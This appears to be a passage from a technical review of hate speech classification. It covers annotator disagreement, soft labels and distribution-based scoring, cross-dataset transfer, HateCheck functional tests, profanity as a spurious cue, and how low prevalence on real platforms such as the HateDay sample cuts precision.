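Prescriptive labelling suits a platform, which needs a classifier that enforces its published policy. Disagreement between annotators then means that someone misapplied a rule or that the codebook has a gap, and the platform can fix either. The guidelines also state the chosen view in writing, so critics can object to it. But somebody has to choose that view, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the process can ignore marginalised people who have no part in it.

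Descriptive labelling suits a researcher who wants to know, for example, how much of a campaign's rhetoric voters consider hateful. Here disagreement is part of the finding, and a low kappa means the public is divided. But the annotators must represent the public, and a sound estimate for a single post takes dozens or hundreds of people. Sap and colleagues had 641 annotators but used only 15 posts.

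Most projects have far fewer annotators, so their selection matters a great deal. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments written in the Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan dialect. For each dialect, three people who had grown up with it judged whether each comment was sexist. In a first pilot, anyone living in the country could take part, and some participants diverged markedly from the rest. Bazaid and Zubiaga then required annotators to be citizens who were born and living in the country. This rule is a reasonable way to capture a community's judgement, but it also defines the community, excluding emigrants and immigrants who may see sexism differently. The annotators for each dialect were two men and one woman, all aged between 20 and 31.

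Some datasets are labelled to measure how annotators' opinions differ (descriptive labelling), and others to apply one consistent rule. A dataset collected for one purpose works poorly for the other. Taking a majority vote over opinions, for example, hides the disagreement and still does not produce a consistent rule.

### Keeping every annotator's label

The main argument for keeping individual labels is that a majority vote discards minority views. Suppose one annotator in five belongs to a group targeted by a coded insult, and that everyone in the group recognises the insult but nobody else does. With three randomly chosen annotators per post, the insult gets a "hateful" majority about 10% of the time. With five, the figure drops to 6%, so adding annotators makes the majority label more stable but less often correct.

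Individual labels let researchers look for cases where the majority may be wrong. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) presents a model that identifies which group a statement targets and predicts how members of that group would rate it. A large gap between that prediction and the majority's label is a reason to recheck the label. The paper cautions that only some disagreement comes from annotators who are better informed or directly affected.

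A spread of opinions doesn't settle whether to remove a post, but a platform can use it to decide. For example, it could remove posts that at least 80% of readers would consider hateful and send those between 40% and 80% to a moderator. Those cut-offs are policy choices that others can debate, whereas a majority vote sets the cut-off at 50% without anyone having chosen it. In "jury learning", which Xu and Jurgens describe, the user picks the make-up of a panel and the model predicts how its members would vote. These methods are less useful to a platform with a detailed written policy, because it needs to know whether a post breaks the rule.

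Another objection is that some disagreement is noise, and a model trained to reproduce noise learns mistakes. Researchers cannot distinguish a slip from a principled disagreement using three labels on a single post, but they often can by looking for patterns over many posts. The Dutch annotator who kept marking anti-immigration statements as racist was plainly not careless, and the researchers could see this only because they had kept each annotator's labels separate.

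Storing individual annotators' labels costs almost nothing, so there is little excuse for publishing only the majority label. But collecting enough labels from each annotator to model them individually is expensive, and for a prescriptive dataset the money is usually better spent on improving the guidelines.

### Training on disagreement

The oldest family of methods that Xu and Jurgens describe assumes that every post has one true label, which annotators report with errors. The best-known version, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each annotator's error rates against that guess, uses them to weight the votes and improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. This approach fits prescriptive labelling, but when applied to opinions it tends to treat a consistent dissenter as unreliable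 and discount that person's vote.

Newer methods predict each annotator's label. Some give a language model a separate final layer for every annotator. Others represent each annotator as a list of numbers, which the model learns from that person's labels and combines with the text. This works for thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few posts. Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models use partial pooling, which means they learn annotators individually but rely on the overall pattern when someone has few labels. They also find that most of this work models differences between people, while few models represent ambiguity in the text or the wording of the instructions.

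A simpler approach trains the classifier on the proportion of annotators who chose each label, called a soft label, instead of the majority vote, called a hard label. If two of three annotators called a comment sexist, the training target is two-thirds instead of 1. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained classifiers on soft labels, macro-F1 stayed about the same. The predictions moved closer to the annotators' judgments on comments that divided them and further away on comments where they were unanimous. Neither soft labels nor separate outputs for each annotator reliably identified the comments annotators disagreed on, so a platform could not depend on either to decide which posts a moderator should see.

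Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained a large language model to give a label, an explanation and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. The training reward was higher when the model's confidence was closer to the share of annotators who had chosen that label. On sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, the model's labels stayed as accurate as before, and it was less overconfident on borderline texts.

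Algorithms meant to preserve minority opinions by predicting each annotator's ratings are least accurate for the people who hold those opinions. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 such algorithms on 46 English datasets and found that they did worse on annotators whose ratings differed more often from other people's ratings of the same text. How many labels a person had contributed made no significant difference, which suggests that collecting more labels from dissenters will not fix the problem.

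### Scoring against a distribution

When six of ten annotators call a post hateful and four do not, the majority label is "hateful". If one model gives the post a 90% probability of being hateful and another gives it 60%, both match the majority label, but the first looks better because it is more confident.

Cross-entropy measures how well a model's predicted distribution over labels matches the annotators' distribution, and lower scores are better. To calculate it, one multiplies the share of annotators who chose each label by the natural logarithm of the model's probability for that label, adds up the results and reverses the sign.

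- For the model at 90%: −(0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1) = 0.06 + 0.92 = 0.98.
- For the model at 60%: −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.31 + 0.37 = 0.67, after rounding.

The model at 60% now scores better. Nearly all of the other model's penalty comes from giving only 10% to an answer that 40% of people chose.

Contested posts raise the average cross-entropy however good the model is. The model at 60% matched the annotators exactly and still scored 0.67, while a perfect prediction on a unanimous post scores 0. Cross-entropy also becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a label that even one annotator chose. For these reasons, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) replaced it in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, a report on a competition in learning from disagreement. For irony they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual share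 for each label. In the example, it is 0.6 for the model at 90% and 0 for the model at 60%.

The irony data consisted of 18,778 pairs of a post and a reply in nine languages, labeled by 506 people. The best system's predicted label distributions had an average distance of 0.42 from the annotators' actual distributions, or about 21 percentage points per reply. A baseline that always predicted the most frequent distribution scored 0.52. Predicting individual annotators' labels was harder. The winning system got 28.9% of the labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team was significantly better than the baseline.

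The two best systems overall prompted models with examples of each annotator's earlier labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which predicted each annotator's answer separately and then pooled the answers into a distribution. The winning team found that such examples improved its results a great deal and that demographic information added almost nothing, which fits the finding that beliefs predict ratings better than race does. But every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not measure how well these systems predict the labels of new annotators.

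The choice of scoring method can change which classifier looks best. According to Bazaid and Zubiaga, the team that ranked first against majority labels at EXIST 2023 came between 14th and 16th when the organisers scored the systems against the distribution of labels. Classifiers with similar scores can also make different mistakes. On their own dataset of Arabic comments, a prompted model and the fine-tuned classifiers had fairly similar macro-F1, but the prompted model flagged religious advice on modesty as sexist, while the fine-tuned ones missed implied sexism.

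Distributions need extra care when one question depends on another. EXIST 2026 has a label for whether a meme is sexist and, only if it is, a label for whether it endorses or condemns sexism. If three of six annotators call a meme sexist and two of those three say it endorses sexism, the share for "sexist and endorsing" is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026) makes the later answers conditional on the first in this way.

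All of these scores treat the annotators' split as the truth, but with few annotators the split is only a rough estimate of how the population would judge the post. If six of ten annotators found a post hateful, and the ten were a random sample, the share of the population who would find it hateful could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

### Hatefulness on a continuous scale

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus deals with disagreement by estimating how strict each annotator is. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 workers in the United States label 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The workers used ordered scales to answer ten questions about each comment, covering matters such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. A statistical model combined the answers into a single score,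 ranging from support for genocide, through dehumanisation, hostility and neutral remarks, to counterspeech and support for the group. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, later presented the data as a resource for research on annotators' perspectives.

The model comes from educational testing, where examiners also differ in strictness. It predicts the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks a given answer rather than the one below it:

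log odds = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − annotator's severity − difficulty of that step on the scale

As the formula is written, an annotator with higher severity is less likely to pick the more hateful answer. For example, when a comment has a hatefulness of 1 and both difficulties are zero on a yes-or-no question, an annotator with a severity of −1 has log odds of 2 and answers "yes" 88% of the time, while an annotator with a severity of 1 has log odds of 0 and answers "yes" half the time. The two will often disagree, but in the model this is a difference between the annotators and doesn't change the comment's score.

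The model can separate an annotator's strictness from a comment's mildness only if annotators label some of the same comments, so every worker labelled 26 comments, 6 of them from a common reference set. The comment scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that annotators need not give identical answers, as long as each interprets the questions consistently. On that view, a low kappa is not a reason to discard a dataset.

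A continuous score also lets researchers choose a threshold after labelling. Someone studying incitement can count only the comments near the genocidal end, while someone studying everyday hostility can set it lower. Kennedy and colleagues trained a language model to predict the ten answers and convert them into the score, and its predictions correlated with the annotators' scores at 0.84. A similar model that predicted the score directly did equally well, so the ten questions help explain a score but hardly improve its accuracy.

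Giving each annotator a single severity for all comments is the weak point. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that novice annotators are more sensitive to hate speech against groups they see as competent. An annotator who is strict about insults to one group and lenient about insults to another has no single severity. The checks Kennedy and colleagues used to remove low-quality raters could also have removed some such annotators.

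## Testing on other datasets

A high score on held-out posts from a classifier's own dataset shows that it can handle more posts of the same kind, meaning posts that one team collected in one way and labelled under one codebook. Most users will run the classifier on posts from elsewhere. The easiest way to check how well it will do there is to test it on datasets that other teams built.

For a hate speech classifier, the test goes as follows:

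1. Choose a training dataset, A, and several others, B, C and D, that differ from it in platform, period or method of collection.
2. Map all the labels onto one scheme, usually hateful and not hateful, and record what happens to labels such as "offensive" that fit neither.
3. Train the classifier on one part of A and use another part to choose settings such as the threshold.
4. Score the finished classifier on the rest of A, then on B, C and D without adjusting anything.
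5. Train a classifier of the same type on B and score it on held-out posts from B. Do the same for C and D.

Researchers often skip the last step, but a drop in score is hard to interpret without it because some datasets are harder than others. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model called NV-Embed to detect implied hate, and their 2025 paper, *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, reports all the scores needed. The Implicit Hate Corpus contains tweets from accounts of American extremist groups, and SBIC contains posts from Reddit and Twitter. DynaHate contains texts that people wrote to fool a classifier, and ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about 13 minorities. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

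| Trained on | Implicit Hate Corpus | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| SBIC | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| The test dataset's own training posts | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The classifier trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus scored higher on ToxiGen than on its own dataset, but still 0.02 lower than a classifier trained on ToxiGen, which scored 0.87. On DynaHate, it scored 0.09 lower than on its own dataset and 0.18 lower than a classifier trained on DynaHate, which scored 0.90. Comparing a classifier's score on a new dataset with its score on its own can therefore understate the loss from training elsewhere. The loss also depends on the direction of transfer. It was 0.10 from the Implicit Hate Corpus to SBIC and 0.15 from SBIC to the Implicit Hate Corpus.

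Part of this drop in performance may come from the labels. In the Implicit Hate Corpus, Cheremetiev and colleagues counted only implied hate as hateful and left out the openly hateful tweets. In SBIC, they counted a post as hateful if its offensiveness score was at least 0.5, so a post can count without attacking any group.

Relabelling a sample can show whether a classifier scores lower on a new dataset because the codebooks differ or because the text does. Suppose a classifier trained on dataset A scores 0.65 on dataset B, while one trained on B scores 0.80 there. The researchers relabel 300 of B's posts under A's codebook and score the first classifier again. If it now reaches 0.78, the difference in codebooks accounts for most of the loss. If it stays at 0.65, the classifier applies A's definition poorly to B's posts and needs training examples from B's source.

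### Authors and topics that appear on both sides

Early hate speech classifiers scored very high on held-out posts, and two 2019 papers explained much of this. Arango and colleagues pointed out that a few users had written most of the hateful posts in a popular dataset, so a random split puts tweets by the same users in both the training and test data.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 hateful tweets, and two accounts wrote 700 of them. A test set made from a random fifth of the data will hold about 200 hateful tweets, 140 of them from those two accounts. A classifier that has learned the accounts' favourite hashtags finds all 140. If it also finds half of the other 60, its overall recall is 85%, but its recall on unseen authors is 50%. The remedy is to split by author, so that all of an account's tweets fall on one side, and to cap the number of tweets from any one account. Nasir, Sharma and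 Jaidka (2023), in *LLMs and Finetuning*, write that Arango and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.54 when they took authorship into account.

Wiegand and colleagues traced other inflated scores to keyword sampling. Because hate is rare, teams usually find it by searching for keywords, and the keywords determine which topics the dataset covers. Suppose a team searches for tweets about women's football because it expects sexism there, then takes its harmless tweets from a general sample. Most tweets about football in the dataset will be sexist, so a classifier can score well by flagging the topic. The held-out tweets have the same imbalance, so the score stays high. Testing on a dataset that another team collected with different keywords will usually expose the problem.

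Errors in newer classifiers suggest that they still learn topics. Cheremetiev and colleagues found that their classifier tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people, while it often missed hateful tweets in discussions of the American right. It was confident and correct on calls to deport immigrants, which are common in the extremist accounts' tweets. Collecting hateful and harmless posts with the same search words reduces this problem, because the topic no longer predicts the label.

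Classifiers did poorly in cross-dataset tests from this period. Nasir and colleagues report that in 2018 Karan and Šnajder trained a classifier on each of nine abuse datasets and found that F1 fell by about half on the other eight. Adding training posts from a second dataset improved the results on six of the nine. Karan and Šnajder concluded that a classifier needs at least some examples from the dataset it will be used on.

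### Near-perfect scores in 2023

Nasir and colleagues' own results suggested that large language models had solved the problem. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA and Vicuna, each with and without fine-tuning, and trained a small classifier on top of each version for each of nine datasets. They tested each of the 36 resulting classifiers on its own dataset and on the other eight. The best F1 on each dataset was between 0.96 and 1 for classifiers trained on it, and between 0.95 and 1 for those trained on another. A classifier trained on posts from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, scored 0.95 on posts from Reddit. The best earlier classifier trained on those Reddit posts had scored 0.78.

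These scores are unreliable evidence of transfer for several reasons. Nasir and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on 1,000 posts from each of the nine datasets, including the ones that later served as unfamiliar test data. They also tested each classifier on the whole of its own dataset, including the 2,000 posts it had trained on. The smallest dataset had 2,995 posts, so two thirds of its test posts were training posts. They suspected that the three datasets with the highest scores were already in the original training text of LLaMA and Vicuna. The scores above are also for the best classifier on each dataset, chosen after seeing the results.

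Nasir and colleagues also made the task easier by how they mapped the labels. In several datasets, they kept the hateful and normal posts and dropped those labelled offensive or abusive, which are the hardest to tell from hate. This cut one dataset from 100,000 posts to 58,812. Another had 1,617 hateful posts among 89,236, so a classifier that labelled every post "not hateful" would have an F1 of 0.99 on that label. Nasir and colleagues report a single F1 without stating whether it is for the hateful label.

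### Better transfer or more similar labels

Later tests are stricter. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) merged 36 English datasets into about 650,000 training examples and used them to fine-tune the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight language model. They kept each dataset's own labels and turned every example into a question and an answer. Across 17 tasks from nine test datasets, the model averaged 0.70, with most tasks scored by macro-F1. The same model trained separately on each dataset averaged 0.68, and the best published results for each task averaged 0.69.

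To measure transfer, Edman and colleagues trained the model nine more times, each time leaving one test dataset out of the training data. The average score fell to 0.56. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 0.50 when prompted with the same questions. Training on other hate speech datasets therefore raised the average by 0.06, and including the test dataset's own examples added another 0.14.

Much of that 0.14 seems to come from learning how a particular team used its labels. In five of the tasks, the model only has to decide whether a post is misogynistic, sexist, hateful or offensive. On these, it averaged 0.67 without fine-tuning, 0.73 after fine-tuning on the other datasets and 0.78 when the test dataset was included, so the dataset's own examples added 0.05. They added much more on tasks with unusual rules. In HatEval, for example, hate counts as targeted only if it is aimed at an individual,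 whereas other datasets also count groups. On a pair of HatEval questions that includes whether hate is targeted, the model scored 0.29 after training on the other datasets, slightly worse than without fine-tuning, and 0.80 when HatEval was included. The prompts did not state this rule, so the model could learn it only from HatEval's examples.

Shared labels probably helped in the leave-one-out test too. When AMI, a misogyny dataset, was left out of training, the model scored 0.78 on AMI's main task, compared with 0.60 without fine-tuning. The remaining 35 datasets included EDOS, the SemEval-2023 sexism data, so the model had trained on thousands of examples of a similar category.

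The checklist method of Girón and colleagues deals with the labels more directly, because only its small decision tree learns from a dataset's labels, not the language model. They trained the tree on one dataset and tested it on four others, and did the same with ordinary fine-tuned classifiers. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The table shows the results for their largest model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, and for BERT, a much smaller model from 2019. Each cell gives the AUC on the training dataset's own test posts, then the average AUC on the other four datasets.

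| Trained on | Checklist with Gemma | Fine-tuned Gemma | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.85, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.89 | 0.87, 0.74 |
| HateXplain | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.92, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.69 |
| Stormfront (a white supremacist forum) | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.95, 0.86 | 0.85, 0.67 |

BERT's score drops by 0.13 to 0.18 on datasets other than its own, while the fine-tuned Gemma's drops by 0.02 to 0.09. The checklist sometimes scores higher on other datasets than on its own, mainly because two of them are easier. The decision tree uses only ten yes-or-no answers, so it can learn little about a dataset's topics or its writers' habits. This makes it stable across datasets but less accurate on its own.

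Girón and colleagues emphasise a relative score, the AUC on another dataset divided by the AUC on the classifier's own, and the checklist usually beats fine-tuning on it. But a low AUC on the classifier's own dataset raises this ratio. One fine-tuned classifier had a relative score of 194% because its AUC on its own dataset was 0.15, which means it usually ranked harmless posts above hateful ones. Measured by AUC alone, the checklist beat fine-tuning on other datasets in 8 of 24 comparisons, and in none where the training data was Measuring Hate Speech, the largest dataset. The checklist is worth trying when the training data is narrow, or when moderators need to explain their decisions.

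The clearest gain in transfer comes from the work on implied hate. When trained and tested on the Implicit Hate Corpus, the best earlier method and Cheremetiev and colleagues' classifier both scored 0.81, so comparing them only on held-out tweets would not have shown a difference. On SBIC, DynaHate and ToxiGen, the earlier method scored 0.64, 0.50 and 0.64, while Cheremetiev and colleagues' classifier scored 0.77, 0.73 and 0.85. Both used the same training data and the label mapping followed earlier work, so more similar labels cannot explain the difference. The test posts could have been in NV-Embed's original training data, but Cheremetiev and colleagues found no mention of these datasets in descriptions of that data.

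### From general hate to misogyny

*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, 2026) tests whether a classifier for harmful posts in general also catches misogyny, using 867 Facebook comments about a media controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a Polish influencer. A Polish version of BERT, trained on 800 posts from the moderated site Wykop.pl, scored an F1 of 0.88 on other posts from that site and 0.57 on the Facebook comments. The same model trained on 693 of the comments scored 0.75 on the rest. HerBERT, another Polish model, scored 0.83, 0.51 and 0.76 on the same three tests.

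Training on a broad range of harms helped. A version of HerBERT that other researchers had trained as a general safety filter scored 0.69 on the comments, though it had not been trained on any of them. It scored 0.75 on Wykop.pl posts, which was worse than the specialised classifiers.

The drop from 0.88 to 0.57 can't be attributed entirely to the difference between general hate and misogyny, because the platform, topic and labelling also changed. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, labelled the comments, and an expert decided only the cases where they disagreed. When the expert labelled 100 comments without seeing the models' answers, GPT-5.5 matched 79% of them, with a kappa of 0.60. The score of 0.75 is probably too high, because the training and test comments came from the same controversy and the classifier could learn its vocabulary. A cleaner test would use misogynistic posts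 from Wykop.pl, labelled under the site's own rules.

### Hand-written test cases

Two datasets can differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell from a low score what to fix. Functional tests check one ability at a time, using short sentences written for the purpose. The best-known set is HateCheck, which Röttger and other researchers published in 2021 and later extended to other languages. Many of its cases pair a hateful sentence with a harmless one that uses similar words, and it repeats sentences with different group names. The invented pairs below follow the same idea.

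| Ability | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Immigrants are vermin." | "Immigrants are not vermin." |
| Quotation | "Women are too stupid to vote." | "My uncle said women are too stupid to vote, so I left." |
| Counter-speech | "Ban all Muslims." | "If you post 'ban all Muslims', you should be ashamed." |
| Reclaimed slur | "Get out of here, [slur]." | "Proud [slur], married twenty years today." |

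A classifier that relies on individual words will give both sentences in a row the same label. Accuracy for each ability shows this, while an average over the whole set can hide it. Edman and colleagues tested their merged model, trained only in English, on the non-English versions. It was nearly perfect on harmless sentences in every language but poor on slurs, which differ between languages. Overall, it did worse on these tests than the same model without fine-tuning.

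Passing a functional test shows much less about a classifier than failing one, which reveals a specific weakness. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) compared prompted models with fine-tuned classifiers on held-out posts and on HateCheck, and the ranking reversed between the two. In Spanish, the best fine-tuned classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.83 on held-out tweets, against 0.69 for the best prompted model, but scored 0.68 against 0.87 on the Spanish HateCheck. In German, the fine-tuned classifier led by 0.80 to 0.78 on held-out posts and trailed by 0.74 to 0.90 on HateCheck.

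The fine-tuned classifiers did worst on HateCheck in languages where few of their training posts were hateful. In French, Hindi and Arabic, between 11% and 23% of the training posts were hateful, and the HateCheck scores were all below 0.27. In Spanish, Italian and German, the share was about 42%, and the best scores were between 0.54 and 0.74. The classifiers trained on few hateful posts probably flagged too little as hateful, so their low scores may be partly due to a threshold that a researcher could lower.

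HateCheck sentences are short and grammatical, and each one tests a single difficulty, whereas real posts contain typos, references to earlier messages, private jokes and several difficulties at once. The test set has also been public since 2021, so newer language models may have trained on it. A classifier that passes HateCheck should still be tested on a random sample of real posts, where its scores can be far lower.

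### Swearing as a false cue

Swear words and hate often occur together in training data, so a classifier can learn to treat swearing as a sign of hate. Ye, Song and colleagues tested this in *Profanity as a cue* (2026) by sorting sentences into four groups based on whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity. The table shows the share of sentences labelled correctly in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans data, averaged over five target groups. The first column shows how often pairs of human annotators agreed. The prompt for the two language models contained no examples.

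| Sentences | Human agreement | Perspective | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gemma 3 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with profanity | 95% | 60% | 81% | 96% |
| Hateful, no profanity | 92% | 13% | 57% | 77% |
| Harmless, no profanity | 96% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Harmless, with profanity | 86% | 95% | 92% | 83% |

Perspective missed 87% of the hateful sentences without profanity. One example in the data translates as "There is no place for homosexuals in Namibia." Recall was more than four times higher when a sentence contained profanity. Weak coverage of these languages doesn't explain that difference, because it would lower Perspective's recall in general.

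Ye and colleagues then edited English sentences from HateCheck. When they masked the swear word in harmless sentences such as "The fucking train is late again", accuracy rose to nearly 100% for many models. When they added a swear word to the end of harmless sentences, accuracy fell sharply, especially for larger models. Adding a swear word to hateful sentences made little difference for the language models, which had already recognised most of the hate. Masking swear words in hateful sentences lowered accuracy a lot, but this is weaker evidence because the masked word was sometimes what made the sentence hateful.

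Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. The prompt instructed them to check for profanity before deciding whether a post was hateful, which may have drawn their attention to the cue the experiment was testing. Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically for moderation, was the least affected by the edits. Researchers can run the same check on their own classifier in an afternoon by adding a swear word to a few hundred harmless posts and counting how many labels change.

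Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, tested a related kind of transfer, between open and implied hate within the same dataset, which keeps the codebook and the source of the posts constant. When they trained RoBERTa on the open hate in the Twitter dataset AbuseEval and tested it on implied hate, it found all the hate, but only 14% of the posts it flagged were hateful, which suggests it flagged almost everything. When they trained it on implied hate and tested it on open hate, 98% of the flagged posts were hateful, but it found only 48% of the hate.

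Zhao and colleagues' own method, CADET, represents a post's motive, target, style and context separately, and trains the classifier to give the same answer when the style changes. It reached an average F1 of 0.82 when moving from open to implied hate across four datasets. They also had GPT-4 reword openly hateful tweets without the slurs and insults, and people kept the 375 versions that preserved the meaning. CADET scored 0.76 on these, while HateBERT, a model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities, scored 0.56. The paper doesn't report the classifiers' scores when the style stays the same, so the size of the drop is unknown.

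### New words, events and targets

The datasets differ in age, among other things, but none of these tests isolates the effect of time. The Implicit Hate Corpus contains tweets from 2015 to 2017. Its classifier already struggled with posts that depend on the politics of the period, such as one about the "alt-lite" collapsing, which makes sense only to readers who know how that group differed from the alt-right.

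Some of the change is a response to moderation. Zhao and colleagues note that people switch from open to coded wording to keep their posts from being removed, so a classifier's success can make its training data obsolete. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of hateful posts. A year later, 30% of hateful posts use a code word that didn't exist when it was trained, and it finds only 10% of those. Its recall falls to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%. A researcher who counted the hateful posts it found would report a decline of about a quarter, even if the amount of hate speech hadn't changed.

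Events change the topics and targets of hate speech. Girón and colleagues cite a review that found shocks such as terrorist attacks can set off waves of online hate. The data that Ye and colleagues used includes sentences about refugees from the war in Ukraine, who are unlikely to have been a common target in tweets from 2017. A classifier trained on older posts might miss attacks on a new target, or it might flag ordinary news about that target because the topic resembles one that used to attract hate.

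To measure the effect of time, researchers can train a classifier on posts from before a certain date and test it on later posts from the same platform, collected with the same search method and labeled with the same codebook. As in any cross-dataset test, they also need a classifier trained on the later posts for comparison. They should report recall and the false-positive rate, which a change in prevalence alone does not affect. A random split can't show the effect of time, because posts about the same event end up in both the training and the test data.

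A prompted model has the same problem with anything that happened after its training ended, although adding a new code word to its prompt takes only a minute. Either way, somebody has to notice the word first. A practical way to do this is to label a few hundred recent posts every few months, including posts the classifier did not flag, because new code words will be in those.

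## Testing on a random sample of real posts

Datasets built from keyword searches contain a far higher share of hate speech than real platforms, where most posts are harmless and unrelated to the topics that attract hate. Classifiers score far lower on a random sample of real posts, which reflects these conditions.

### How rarity lowers precision

The classifier in the first section's worked example flags 80% of hateful posts and 5% of the others. Suppose a researcher runs it on 100,000 posts, of which 0.7% are hateful.

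| Reference label | Flagged as hateful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Not hateful | 4,965 | 94,335 | 99,300 |
| Total | 5,525 | 94,475 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,525 flagged posts, 560 are hateful, so precision is 10%, compared with 94% on the collection that was half hateful. F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.18. Both fall because the same 5% false-positive rate now applies to 99,300 harmless posts instead of 500. A platform that deleted every flagged post would make about nine wrong removals for each correct one. A researcher who reported the flagged share as the share of hate speech would publish 5.5%, about eight times the true figure.

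If π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

The next table shows the formula's results for several levels of prevalence, with recall held at 80%. The last column gives the false-positive rate at which half of the flagged posts would be hateful.

| Share of posts that are hateful | Precision with a 5% false-positive rate | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
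|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 80% |
| 10% | 64% | 8.9% |
| 1.7% (tweets from India) | 22% | 1.4% |
| 0.7% | 10% | 0.56% |
| 0.2% (tweets from Kenya) | 3% | 0.16% |

The most important improvement, a lower false-positive rate, can have little effect on precision in a balanced test collection. Cutting the rate from 5% to 0.56% would raise precision from 10% to 50% on the platform, but only from 94% to 99% on the balanced collection. With only 500 harmless posts, the estimate of 0.56% would also be based on about three false alarms.

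The formula assumes that the false-positive rate is the same on the platform as in the test set, which may not be true. Harmless posts found by keyword search are often rude or about a sensitive topic, so a classifier may flag them more often than it flags posts about everyday topics. The calculation gives an estimate, but researchers still have to measure the false-positive rate on real posts.

### HateDay

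Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay, the dataset behind the 0.7% figure, from all 375 million public tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022. After dropping retweets, they randomly drew 240,000 tweets, with 20,000 for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 20,000 for each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States).

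Three annotators per sample labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label became the final one. Before starting, they practised on batches of 100 posts until their Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, though high agreement is easy to reach when most tweets are plainly neutral. Every sample had more offensive tweets than hateful ones, from 2.5 times as many in French to 19 times as many in Portuguese.

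The team then tested Perspective, openly available fine-tuned classifiers and two small prompted models on HateDay, on existing academic datasets and on the HateCheck test sentences. Average precision across models, languages and countries was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. The table shows Perspective's average precision on each. HateCheck has no Indonesian or Turkish version, and Perspective does not officially support Turkish.

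| Language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 97% | 40% | 38% |
| Spanish | 96% | 51% | 34% |
| German | 96% | 54% | 19% |
| Portuguese | 95% | 31% | 15% |
| Indonesian | – | 66% | 11% |
| Arabic | 90% | 19% | 10% |
| English | 95% | 59% | 10% |
| Turkish | – | 31% | 7% |

Perspective's academic scores are a poor guide to which languages it handles best in practice. English has the most labelled data and the second-highest academic score but ranks near the bottom on real tweets, while French hardly changes.

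Part of the drop from 40% to 9.4% occurs simply because the academic datasets contain far more hate, and 9.4% is still more than ten times what a random ranking would score on HateDay. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from hate being rarer and how much from the posts being harder to classify. Comparing recall at a fixed false-positive rate would separate the two. Platforms have to deal with the rarity anyway, and the results are bad for them either way. The best model had no threshold in any of the 12 samples at which precision and recall both exceeded 50%, and the highest F1 was 0.47, for India.

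#### Why the scores are low

Offensive tweets account for many of the false alarms. Among the 50 tweets that the best model scored highest in each sample, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful. In five of the samples, including the English and United States samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the top of the ranking. In other false alarms, the user mentioned hate without expressing it, for example by asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. Some false alarms were replies that nobody could judge without seeing the tweet they answered.

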